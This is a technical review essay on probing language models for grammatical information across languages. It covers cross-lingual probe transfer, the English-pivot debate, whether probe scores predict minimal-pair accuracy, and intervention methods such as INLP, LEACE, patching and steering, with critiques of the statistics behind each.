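The probe classifies a sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. Each sentence's vector is the last layer's hidden state at the closing punctuation mark, minus the average vector for that mark. The subtraction keeps the probe from relying on whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

Li and Kim call a probe successful on a dataset if its accuracy over 100 runs is significantly higher than that of the same probe fitted on shuffled labels, after a correction for multiple tests. Its average accuracy must also be at least 5% higher. They chose the 5% margin by probing sentences just before the word that makes them ungrammatical, where no probe should succeed. There the difference from the shuffled version ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%.

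The threshold for success is low, since shuffled labels give about 50% and a probe that averages 56% can count as successful. In the five models tested across languages, successful probes averaged 66.6% in English and 61.4% in the other languages. A high success rate therefore means that many datasets contain a weak signal, not that the probe can classify sentences reliably.

In English, Li and Kim fitted the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets covering different grammatical phenomena. It succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

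They also checked whether the probe was detecting something else that goes with grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so they fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. In another test, they took directions φ for properties such as truth and plausibility, and removed the part of θ that lay along them:

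θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / |φ|²) φ.

This hardly affected success. By contrast, removing the average direction from other grammaticality probes reduced accuracy to chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal when it is there. These controls make the English result fairly convincing.

The comparison between languages used one set of probes fitted on the language being tested, always leaving out the dataset used for testing, and another set fitted on English. With the English probes, the success rate fell only slightly in the two Llama models but drastically in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, though some probes still succeeded in every model.

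Li and Kim conclude that models can develop a general encoding of grammaticality across languages, and do so most faithfully when explicitly trained on multilingual text. This conclusion fits Llama and OLMo-7B, the latter built mainly for English, but not Qwen3, which covers 119 languages and dialects.

The choice of layer may explain Qwen3's result. Li and Kim probed only the last layer, but languages tend to overlap most in the middle layers, so Qwen3-4B could have a shared encoding there that is no longer detectable in the last. Repeating the transfer test at every layer would show whether it does.

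The drop also combines a change of language with a change of dataset. A probe fitted on French sentences was tested on other French sentences from the same benchmark, which probably have similar vocabulary and templates. A probe fitted on English did not have that advantage. Li and Kim have two Russian benchmarks, which would allow a fairer comparison. If a probe fitted on one does poorly on the other, some of the loss comes from changing benchmarks rather than languages.

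### Do similar languages transfer better?

If models reuse the same encoding for similar grammar, probes should transfer better between languages with similar syntax. *Investigating the Structural Properties of Linguistic Biases in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests this in Aya Expanse 8B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.2 3B. The researchers trained a part-of-speech probe on each of 13 languages, tested it on the others, and compared the results with URIEL, a database of how languages differ in syntax, sounds and location.

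Transfer accuracy correlated with syntactic similarity, most strongly in the early to middle layers. The cosine similarity of translated words and sentences also correlated with syntactic similarity in nearly every layer. All of these correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

The correlation's significance is probably overstated. Thirteen languages form 78 pairs, but each language appears in 12 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. If the model handles Japanese badly, all 12 pairs that include Japanese may have low scores. A better test would shuffle the names of the languages in the URIEL table thousands of times and count how often the shuffled correlation is as high as the real one.

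Syntax is also hard to separate from the other features that related languages share. Spanish, Italian and Portuguese have similar grammar, but also the same script and many similar words. The authors acknowledge that they didn't control for lexical overlap, tokenisation or script. Turkish would help separate these factors, because it puts the verb last, like Japanese and Korean, but uses the same script as English and Dutch. If syntax matters most, a probe trained on Turkish should transfer better to Korean than to Dutch. The study's 13 languages include all of these, so its existing results could test this.

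### Directions that identify the language

One part of a hidden state can identify the language while another encodes grammatical number the same way in every language. Being able to decode the language is therefore not evidence against a shared encoding.

Kim and Lee found that their language probes stayed accurate in later layers, with averages from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. They also assigned each token in the vocabulary to the language whose direction (the probe's weights for that language) was closest to the token's vector. In models trained on a lot of Chinese, 16.43% of the tokens assigned to Chinese contained Chinese characters, compared with 3.90% in models trained mainly on English. They interpret this difference as an effect of the training data on the model's geometry.

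The tokenizers may be responsible instead. Even if tokens were assigned at random, Chinese tokens would appear in proportion to their share of the vocabulary, which is larger in a tokenizer designed for Chinese. Kim and Lee would need to subtract the share expected by chance. The five models also provide only two vocabularies to compare, because the three Chinese-inclusive models all belong to the Qwen2.5 family and the two English-centric ones to the Llama 3 family.

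Their figures for Spanish, French and German are low (2% or less) largely because they identified these languages' tokens by looking for accented letters, so an ordinary Spanish word such as *casa* wouldn't count as Spanish.

### Do models pass through English?

Languages could also share an encoding because the model internally converts everything into one dominant language. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues reported evidence of this in Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. When Llama-2 translates from French to Chinese, for example, the lens may give the English word a high probability in the later middle layers, before the Chinese word becomes more probable.

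Basirat found little sign that BLOOM uses English as a pivot. If it did, the vectors of other languages would move closer to the English ones in the middle layers, but they diverged most from English there. Information about a token's language also increased with depth, and was greater for languages in BLOOM's training data than for languages outside it, such as German and Finnish. Basirat concludes that BLOOM mainly develops a separate space for each language.

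Basirat's findings call for caution for several reasons. The study names BLOOM-1.7B but lists 1,536 dimensions, the width of BLOOM-1.1B, so one of the two must be wrong. Basirat also reduced the vectors to the directions that contain 95% of the variance. In larger BLOOM models, a couple of directions can contain more than 95% of the variance but almost no information about language. If the probes used the reduced vectors, scores in early layers may be low only because the reduction discarded the relevant directions. Separate spaces also don't rule out a pivot, since a French sentence's vector could be far from the English ones and still contain information about English words.

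The logit lens can't easily settle the matter for BLOOM. Basirat cites work by Belrose and colleagues showing that in BLOOM and some other models, the lens often just returns the input token. The same problem weakens *LinguaMap*'s evidence from word probabilities in the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM.

The two sides of this dispute mostly use different methods, and the methods themselves disagree. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied both kinds of probe to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

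- A representation-based probe models the hidden states of each language as a cloud of points at each layer, and calculates which cloud a new hidden state most likely belongs to.
- A decoding-based probe turns the hidden state into words and checks what language they are in. The study used both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's hidden states into the form the last layer uses.

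On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the representation-based probe did. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens favoured the language of the question, perhaps because it is trained to make every layer's prediction match the final output. The two kinds of probe also rarely indicated the same language at any point in the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, a Swiss multilingual model.

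The representation-based probe and the logit lens can disagree about the same vector and both be right, because the first detects the language of the input and the second detects the language of the highest-scoring word. Suppose a model processing French has the hidden state (3, 2), and that French hidden states cluster around (3, 2) and English ones around (−3, 2). The representation-based probe will choose French with near certainty. Suppose also that the scoring step uses the vector (0, 2) for the English word for the next concept and (0.5, 1) for the French word. The English word scores 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 4 and the French word scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 3.5, so the logit lens gives English 62% of the probability the two words share.

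Both methods can also bias the result. The representation-based probe is trained on hidden states labelled with the input language, so it will tend to detect that language wherever it remains decodable. The logit lens scores words in the output vocabulary, and English words may score highly because they are so common in the training data.

Bayazit and colleagues write that they "cannot adjudicate which (if any) best reflects internal computation", because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. They didn't test interventions, which could show whether changing the English-like part of a hidden state alters a French answer.

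Despite the disagreement, an English pivot is more plausible in Llama-2 than in a model with a broader mix of languages, such as BLOOM, where English makes up only 30% of the training data. In translations between languages other than English, the decoding-based probe gave English words a relatively high probability in Llama-2, a lower one in the more multilingual Aya-23 and the lowest in Apertus. The probe's general bias towards English can't easily explain these differences, because the same method produced all three results.

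## Do probe scores predict what the model does?

If models rely on the grammatical information that probes recover, we might expect those with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. To test this, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't involve a probe.

### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and one not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For a decoder-only model, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, as in this example with invented natural logarithms:

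| Part of the sentence | "The keys to the cabinet are old." | "The keys to the cabinet is old." |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −18.2 | −18.2 |
| are / is | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| old | −6.0 | −5.8 |
| . | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | −26.8 | −27.1 |

The acceptable sentence's log probability is higher by 0.3, which makes it e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as probable, so the model passes. The first five words cancel out because they are the same in both sentences. The word "old" is slightly more probable after "is", so words after the verb can also affect the result.

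Accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, and guessing gives 50%. BLiMP, the best-known collection for English, has 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each, generated from templates and grouped into 13 grammatical phenomena.

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is another measure of behaviour, but it also depends on the fine-tuning. A low score may reflect poor training on the task rather than a weakness in the original model. This probably happened with multilingual BERT in the XNLI experiment by Kakarla and colleagues.

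### Thirty-two models in English

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether syntax probes predict BLiMP accuracy. It covered 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoder-only models, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. None was from the BLOOM or Qwen families.

They trained three syntax probes on about 40,000 English sentences:

- The structural probe maps hidden states to a space where distances match those in the parse tree.
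- The orthogonal structural probe has the same goal, but can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each dimension.
- The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

They subtracted each word's layer 0 vector from its later hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then applied the probe to BLiMP's acceptable sentences at each model's best layer, which was usually in the first half.

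A model with generally better hidden states might do well on both the probe and BLiMP for reasons unrelated to syntax. The researchers therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so it can't benefit from part-of-speech information.

The main analysis fits a straight line through 32 points, one per model:

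BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error.

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, with a penalty for the number of predictors. It can fall slightly below zero when the line accounts for none of that variation.

| Predictor | Slope β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
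| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control probe, at the structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control probe, at the head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

No syntax probe predicts accuracy significantly. The only significant predictor is a version of the control probe, and its slope is tiny.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. This is too strong for a sample of 32 models. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are different sizes of the same family.

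### The exception: anaphor agreement

The results differed for one of the 13 phenomena, anaphor agreement, which tests pairs such as "The girl hurt herself" and "The girl hurt himself". The structural probe predicted accuracy on these pairs with an adjusted R² of 0.268 (p = 0.019), and the orthogonal probe with 0.364 (p = 0.002). Both p-values are corrected for testing 13 phenomena. The head-word probe did not predict accuracy.

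The researchers advise against reading much into this, because the control probe also significantly predicted a different phenomenon, irregular forms, with pairs such as "the broken window" and "the broke window" (adjusted R² 0.299, p = 0.009). It's hard to see why distances between GloVe vectors should matter for such pairs, so a correlation between one probe and one phenomenon is weak evidence that syntax in the hidden states explains the model's behaviour.

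That warning is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the anaphor result. Both structural probes remained significant predictors of anaphor agreement when the control probe was added to the regression, and the control probe didn't predict it by itself. But the two structural probes measure nearly the same thing, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Repeating the analysis on new models would be the best way to settle the question.

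### Does the probe find the edge that matters?

A whole-tree score includes many links that are irrelevant to the pair, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single links in four difficult datasets. Two cover subject-verb agreement, and two cover questions where a word such as "what" is linked to a distant verb. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". If the model relies on this link, it should pass more often on sentences where the probe recovers the link.

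In three of the four datasets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. A match means that the probe found the edge and the model passed, or that both failed. If the probe succeeds on a share a of the sentences and the model on a share b, and the two are unrelated, the expected match rate is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = b = 0.6, unrelated outcomes would match 52% of the time, which looks close to the published rates. But a match rate can also be low because one task is easier than the other. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, it can't exceed 60%, even if the model passes only where the probe succeeds. A clearer measure would be the model's accuracy when the probe finds the edge minus its accuracy when the probe misses it.

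The test also has a timing problem for the 21 decoder-only models. The model computes the probability of "aggravate" from the hidden state at "vase", before it processes the verb. The probe measures the distance between the hidden states at "prints" and "aggravate", and the latter exists only once the model has processed the verb. The probe may therefore recover a link that the model hadn't yet computed when it predicted the verb. Probing for the subject's number at "vase" would be closer to what the prediction requires.

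Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 datasets had at least five models whose tree scores were significantly higher for the sentence pairs they passed than for those they failed.

### Limits of the 32-model study

The study covers only English. The researchers suggest that a failure in English would probably also occur in other languages, but English verbs mark little agreement, and a language with richer morphology might give a different result.

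The models' accuracies are also close together, because most of the models do well on BLiMP. This narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect, just as height predicts little about success among basketball players who are all very tall.

Pooling different architectures may also hide a relationship between probe scores and accuracy. Decoder-only models can't use later words, which limits their tree scores but not their ability to predict the next word. They could therefore have lower probe scores than encoders and still pass as many pairs, even if higher probe scores went with higher accuracy within each group. The researchers also had to score encoders differently, by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

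### Shared neurons in BLOOM

Wang and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about BLOOM. They asked whether it transfers better between languages when it stores their grammar in the same places. To find those places, they used intrinsic probing, which looks for the hidden-state dimensions, or "neurons", that are most informative about a feature.

The method first trains a linear probe while randomly hiding different sets of dimensions, so that the probe learns to work with whatever subset it gets. A search then picks the dimension that best predicts the labels on validation data, adds the one that helps most in combination with it, and continues until it has 50. The researchers repeated this for each feature and language, and kept all forms of a word on the same side of the data split. For two languages A and B,

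overlap = (neurons in both A's 50 and B's 50) / 50.

If French and Spanish share 10 of their 50 neurons for number, their overlap is 20%.

They measured overlap for number, gender and part of speech at layers 13 and 17, in checkpoints saved during the training of BLOOM-560m, BLOOM-1.1B and BLOOM-1.7B. Some released checkpoints were duplicates, and removing them left only four for BLOOM-1.7B. They fine-tuned each remaining checkpoint on English data, then tested it on XNLI in 7 other languages and on part-of-speech tagging in 11.

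The table shows the correlation between overlap and transfer, with p-values in brackets. The "average" correlations use one point per checkpoint, averaged over languages, while the "pairwise" correlations use a separate point for each pairing of English with a target language.

| Model | Checkpoints | XNLI, average | XNLI, pairwise | Tagging, average | Tagging, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
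| BLOOM-560m | 6 | 0.808 (0.052) | 0.568 (<0.001) | 0.940 (0.005) | 0.612 (<0.001) |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 8 | 0.804 (0.016) | 0.723 (<0.001) | 0.831 (0.011) | 0.638 (<0.001) |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 4 | 0.395 (0.605) | 0.572 (0.001) | 0.258 (0.742) | 0.534 (<0.001) |

For BLOOM-1.7B, the pairwise correlations are moderate and significant, while the correlations between averages are not significant. The averages provide almost no evidence, because with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach p < 0.05. The pairwise p-values are too low, because the points are not independent. Four checkpoints and seven languages give 28 points for XNLI, but all seven languages share the same model at each checkpoint, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

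### How much overlap would chance produce?

If each language's 50 neurons were chosen at random from d dimensions, each neuron in one set would have a 50/d chance of being in the other. The expected overlap, as a fraction of each set, would therefore be 50/d.

| Model | Dimensions | Neurons shared by chance | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 1,024 | 2.4 | 4.9% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 1,536 | 1.6 | 3.3% |
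| BLOOM-1.7B | 2,048 | 1.2 | 2.4% |

Some published overlaps are not far above the level expected by chance. In the fully trained BLOOM-560m, overlap averaged over layers was 7% for case, 8% for mood and 15% for tense. Chance accounts for more than half of the overlap for case and mood, but only a third for tense. Overlap was higher for number and gender.

Wang and colleagues also found that BLOOM-560m had the highest overlap of the three models for most of training. Chance alone would put its overlap 2.4 percentage points above BLOOM-1.7B's, so only a larger lead would need another explanation.

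Larger models may store the same information in more neurons. Suppose 60 neurons are equally informative about grammatical number in a small model and 100 in a large one, and both English and Spanish use all of them. If the search picks 50 at random for each language, the expected overlap is 50/60 = 83% in the small model and 50/100 = 50% in the large one, even though the two languages share all of these neurons in both models. A researcher could check for this by running the search once on each half of the English data. The overlap between the two English results shows how high a score the method can give.

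The chance level can also be higher than 50/d if a few neurons are useful for almost every feature. Comparing unrelated features, such as number in French and tense in Spanish, would give a better baseline. These problems have little effect on the correlations within a single model, because subtracting the same baseline from every checkpoint leaves a correlation unchanged.

### Training progress as a common cause

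Overlap and transfer could be correlated only because both rise as the model learns. The correlation would then not show that shared neurons make transfer possible.

Two bad checkpoints give the clearest evidence that overlap and transfer have a common cause. At step 600,000 of BLOOM-560m and step 400,000 of BLOOM-1.1B, overlap fell almost to zero and transfer was close to random. Performance also dropped in English, the language of the fine-tuning data. Losing shared neurons wouldn't obviously harm a model in English, so something more general seems to have gone wrong. Wang and colleagues mention an error in saving the checkpoint as one possibility.

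A single bad checkpoint can create a strong correlation, as these invented figures show:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (%) | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| Transfer accuracy (%) | 52 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 52 | 33 |

The correlation is exactly 0 over the first five checkpoints but 0.97 when the sixth is included. Sudden drops like this may explain why the two BLOOM models that have them show high average correlations, while BLOOM-1.7B, whose overlap rose steadily, doesn't. Recalculating the correlations without the bad checkpoints would test this.

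Another test could compare languages within one checkpoint, which holds training progress constant. If Spanish shares more neurons with English than Hindi does, it should transfer better. But Spanish has more training data than Hindi and is closer to English, and either difference could raise both overlap and transfer.

Languages can also become easier to align without sharing any neurons. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models each trained on a single language. A rotation fitted on translated sentences can map one model's hidden states onto another's, and the match improves with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. Alignment can therefore increase just because each model gets better at its own language.

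### Why both studies can be right

The two studies seem to disagree, but they measured different things:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each point is | a finished model | a checkpoint, or a language at a checkpoint |
| Probe measure | how much of the parse tree is decodable | how many neurons two languages share |
| Behaviour | minimal pairs, no fine-tuning | transfer after fine-tuning on English |
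| Languages | English | 13 for probing, up to 12 for transfer |

During training, a model starts with almost no ability and ends up handling many languages, so most measures of its quality will correlate. Finished models differ much less, and small differences in their probe scores can come from the probe, the number of dimensions or the architecture. A probe score may therefore help show when a model learned something, but be useless for choosing between two good models.

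So a higher probe score for BLOOM-1.7B than for Qwen2, or the reverse, wouldn't be enough to predict which model makes fewer grammatical errors. Those errors would have to be measured directly.

### Minimal pairs in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) made such measurements possible in many more languages. The benchmark has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all about agreement in number, person or gender between a subject and a verb or participle.

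The dataset was built automatically from Universal Dependencies and UniMorph, a database of word forms. The program finds a subject and its verb in a real sentence, checks in the treebank whether the language requires them to agree, and then swaps the verb for a form that doesn't. The check is necessary because of languages like Turkish, where 84% of verbs that follow a plural subject are singular. A model that gave the singular form a higher probability there would be right.

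The researchers tested 42 models, including Qwen3 but not BLOOM or Qwen2. The table gives accuracy for some of the languages in BLOOM's training data. Goldfish is a set of small models, each trained on at most 1 gigabyte of text in one language.

| Language | Qwen3-14B (%) | Llama3-70B (%) | Goldfish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.3 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Hindi | 98.4 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Tamil | 97.1 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
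| Arabic | 91.9 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Marathi | 86.3 | 85.4 | 95.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with model size and with the amount of web text in a language. Qwen3-14B averaged 94.8% in the most common tenth of the languages and 74.1% in the least common 60%. But the Goldfish models were significantly better than every other model in 14 languages. Further training to follow instructions lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

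Models were also more likely to fail when the tokenizer split the correct form into more pieces than the incorrect one. Each extra piece adds a negative term to the sentence's log-probability, so a language whose correct forms often have more pieces than the incorrect ones may look harder than it is.

Many of the scores are too high to be useful for testing probes. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark "fairly simple" and points out that small Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. If every model passes 98% of the Hindi pairs, the results vary too little for a probe to predict much. Harder pairs exist for some languages, but their scores aren't comparable between languages because the pairs were made in different ways. *RuBLiMP* (2024) reports that some collections used templates, some translated English material, and others took examples from linguistics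 papers.

MultiBLiMP has no Swahili, but it includes 11 of the 13 languages in which Wang and colleagues probed BLOOM. The other two are Chinese and Vietnamese, whose verbs don't agree with their subjects. A researcher could use MultiBLiMP to run a better test on BLOOM-1.7B. In sentences where the subject comes first, a probe would predict the subject's number from the hidden state just before the verb. The researcher would then compare, for each language, how often the model passes when the probe is right and when it is wrong. The researcher could also get the actual amount of training text from ROOTS, whereas Jumelet and colleagues had to estimate it from web data for their models.

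### Does better alignment mean better answers?

Other multilingual studies relate performance to cross-lingual alignment, meaning how similar a model's vectors are for a sentence and its translation. *MEXA*, a 2025 method by Kargaran et al., scores each language by how well its sentences can be matched to their English translations using these vectors. Models are more accurate on tests of understanding in languages with higher scores. But more training data in a language would probably raise both its score and the model's accuracy.

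Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, reduced this problem by comparing questions within one language. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, and compared those it also got right in another language, such as Hindi, with those it got wrong. For each question, they checked whether the text combined with each answer was closer to its own translation than to the translation with a different answer.

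In 30 of 33 comparisons, alignment was higher for the questions the model got right, but only 8 of the differences were significant. The comparisons are also not independent, because they come from 11 combinations of language and test, each measured in three ways. Simple questions may be easier both to align and to answer, which could produce the same pattern. The share of questions that count as aligned also depends on the criterion. In one Hindi test, it was 92.9% at layer 14, but only 64.9% when translations also had to be more similar than two different answers in the same language.

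*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studies transfer through examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Alignment in the last layer correlated with transfer much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, though the strength varied between tasks and models. If this holds generally, measuring alignment is more useful for choosing a source language than looking up linguistic similarity.

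A correlation doesn't show what increasing the alignment would do. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tried increasing it in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained XLM-R to give translations similar vectors, using four language pairs and seven combinations of training objectives. They then trained it on English examples of two tasks and tested it in nine other languages.

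The extra alignment made little difference when the whole model was fine-tuned. Accuracy changed by −0.03 to +0.04 from 0.72 in part-of-speech tagging, and by −0.04 to +0.01 from 0.88 in classifying sentences by topic. But when the model was frozen and only a linear layer on top was trained, every combination that included sentence-level alignment raised topic classification accuracy by 0.10 to 0.15, from 0.72. Token-level alignment alone lowered it by 0.06 to 0.20.

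A linear layer on a frozen model is a linear probe, so the second set-up tests probe transfer. Better alignment made the English probe work much better in other languages but barely changed the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can probably make up for poor alignment by changing the hidden states. Veitsman and colleagues also found that alignment and the tasks often required nearly unrelated changes to the model's parameters, so improving one didn't improve the other. Their intervention was fairly weak, though. Most cosines rose by less than 0.02, partly because some were already near 0.98.

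*AlignX* (2025) reports that its two-stage alignment training improved large language models' scores on several multilingual benchmarks and narrowed the gaps between languages. Such training may also help in ways unrelated to alignment, for example by exposing the model to more text in its weaker languages. A researcher could separate these effects by training a second copy of the model on the same texts without the alignment objective.

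## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, a researcher can change a hidden state while the model is running, let the remaining layers process the changed state, and compare the output with a prediction made beforehand. This intervention is a more direct test than correlating probe scores with behaviour, as in the 32-model study. Such correlations can't show that the model uses what the probe finds, because a third factor may affect both the scores and the behaviour.

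Almost any change to a hidden state alters the output somehow, so the test needs a specific prediction. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", changing the subject's number from plural to singular in the hidden state should raise the probability of "is" relative to "are", but have little effect on the choice between "is" and "was".

The result can also depend on the layer. By layer 15, attention may already have copied the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet". Changing the hidden state at "keys" would then have no effect, even though the model used the number from "keys" in earlier layers. Researchers therefore usually repeat the test at several layers.

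### Removing a direction

The simplest intervention removes the direction that the probe relies on. If w is the probe's weight vector divided by its length, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

The table applies this to four nouns with invented two-dimensional vectors. The probe can separate singular from plural by the first number alone, so w = (1, 0). For "children", w · h = 1 and the new vector is (1, 3) − (1, 0) = (0, 3).

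| Noun | Original | One removal | Two removals (INLP) | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| child | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| books | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| children | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Average squared change | – | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

One removal isn't enough here, because a new probe that answers "plural" when the second number is above 2 still gets three of the four nouns right. *Null It Out* (2020) describes the same problem in real vectors and proposes iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. In the example, the second round moves every noun to (0, 0), which removes the difference between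 people and things along with grammatical number.

Mean projection avoids this by removing the direction that joins the two class averages, here (−1, −1) and (1, 1). "Book" and "books" then have the same vector, as do "child" and "children", but people and things remain distinct. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender. The single projection removed about as much linear gender information and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

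LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the removal with a closed formula, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives as

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts μ from the vector and rescales the result so that all directions vary equally. P then picks out the part that varies with the label, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling before the formula subtracts that part from the original vector. For the four nouns, this amounts to subtracting the first number from both numbers.

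After LEACE, the vectors for both classes have the same average, so a linear probe can't lower its expected loss by using them. Among methods that guarantee this with a linear map and a shift, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors. For a property with two values, such as singular or plural, it removes at most one direction. The guarantee covers only linear probes, and it is exact only for data with the same averages and covariances as the data used to fit LEACE.

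*LEACE* (2023) shows that an even simpler version is enough when the researcher knows every token's label, as in a treebank. This version subtracts the part of each vector that the label predicts. For grammatical number, this moves the singular and plural averages to the same point.

### Patching: replacing one hidden state with another

Removing number information produces a vector that is neither singular nor plural, which may never occur when the model processes ordinary text. Activation patching instead uses a hidden state that the model computed for another sentence. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copies the hidden state at "keys" into the singular run at the position of "key", and lets the model continue.

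The usual measure is m = log p(are) − log p(is). The effect of patching is

(m after patching − m for the singular sentence) / (m for the plural sentence − m for the singular sentence).

If m is −2 for the singular sentence, 3 for the plural one and 1 after patching, the effect is 3/5 = 0.6, so patching closed 60% of the gap.

Patching a whole hidden state also transfers everything else it contains. In the extreme case, patching the last token's state after the last layer always reproduces the other sentence's prediction, which says nothing about number. To test the probe's direction specifically, the researcher replaces only the component along w:

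h′ = h(singular) + (w · h(plural) − w · h(singular)) w.

Rocchetti and Ferrara describe earlier studies that used INLP in a similar way. In "The cat that chased the dog [blank] sleeping", the researcher shifts the vector of "cat" towards plural along the directions that INLP found. If the prediction changes from "is" to "are", the model was using the grammatical number of "cat" to choose the verb.

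### Steering: adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αw.

With a plural direction, a positive α should raise the probability of "are" relative to "is", and a negative α should lower it. Researchers usually try several values of α, which makes it easy to report only the one that worked. It's better to choose α on one set of sentences, test it on another, and show the results for the whole range of values.

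Steering shows that a direction can control the output, but the unmodified model may not rely on it, so it helps to use both steering and removal. For example, adding, near the output, the vector that the scoring step uses for "are" will make "are" more likely regardless of how the model handles grammatical number. Testing many verbs, such as "has" and "have" or "runs" and "run", helps rule out this single-word effect.

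### Controls for interventions

The first control is a random change to the hidden state, as large as the change from removing the probe's direction. Removing the same number of random directions isn't enough, because that usually changes a hidden state very little. In BLOOM-1.7B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, removing one random direction from a hidden state of length 50 typically changes it by about 50/√2,048 ≈ 1.1. If removing the probe's direction changes it by 10, the control should also change it by 10.

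Another control is a task that the intervention shouldn't affect. Removing grammatical number, for example, should impair agreement but not the model's ability to choose between "yesterday" and "tomorrow" after a past-tense verb. If both get worse, the intervention has probably damaged the hidden state more generally.

After a removal, the researcher should train new probes at the same layer and at later ones. If the probe at the same layer succeeds, the removal was incomplete. If it fails but a later one succeeds, the model has recovered the information from elsewhere, such as other tokens or a non-linear trace in the same vector. An unchanged output then wouldn't show that the model could do without the information.

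### What amnesic probing found in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, an influential early paper, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a model doesn't always use the information a probe can decode. They used INLP to remove six properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

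| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
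| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any information was removed. Removing information about phrase boundaries didn't reduce that accuracy, although a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing the most common label. BERT's last step therefore doesn't seem to depend on this information, though earlier layers might.

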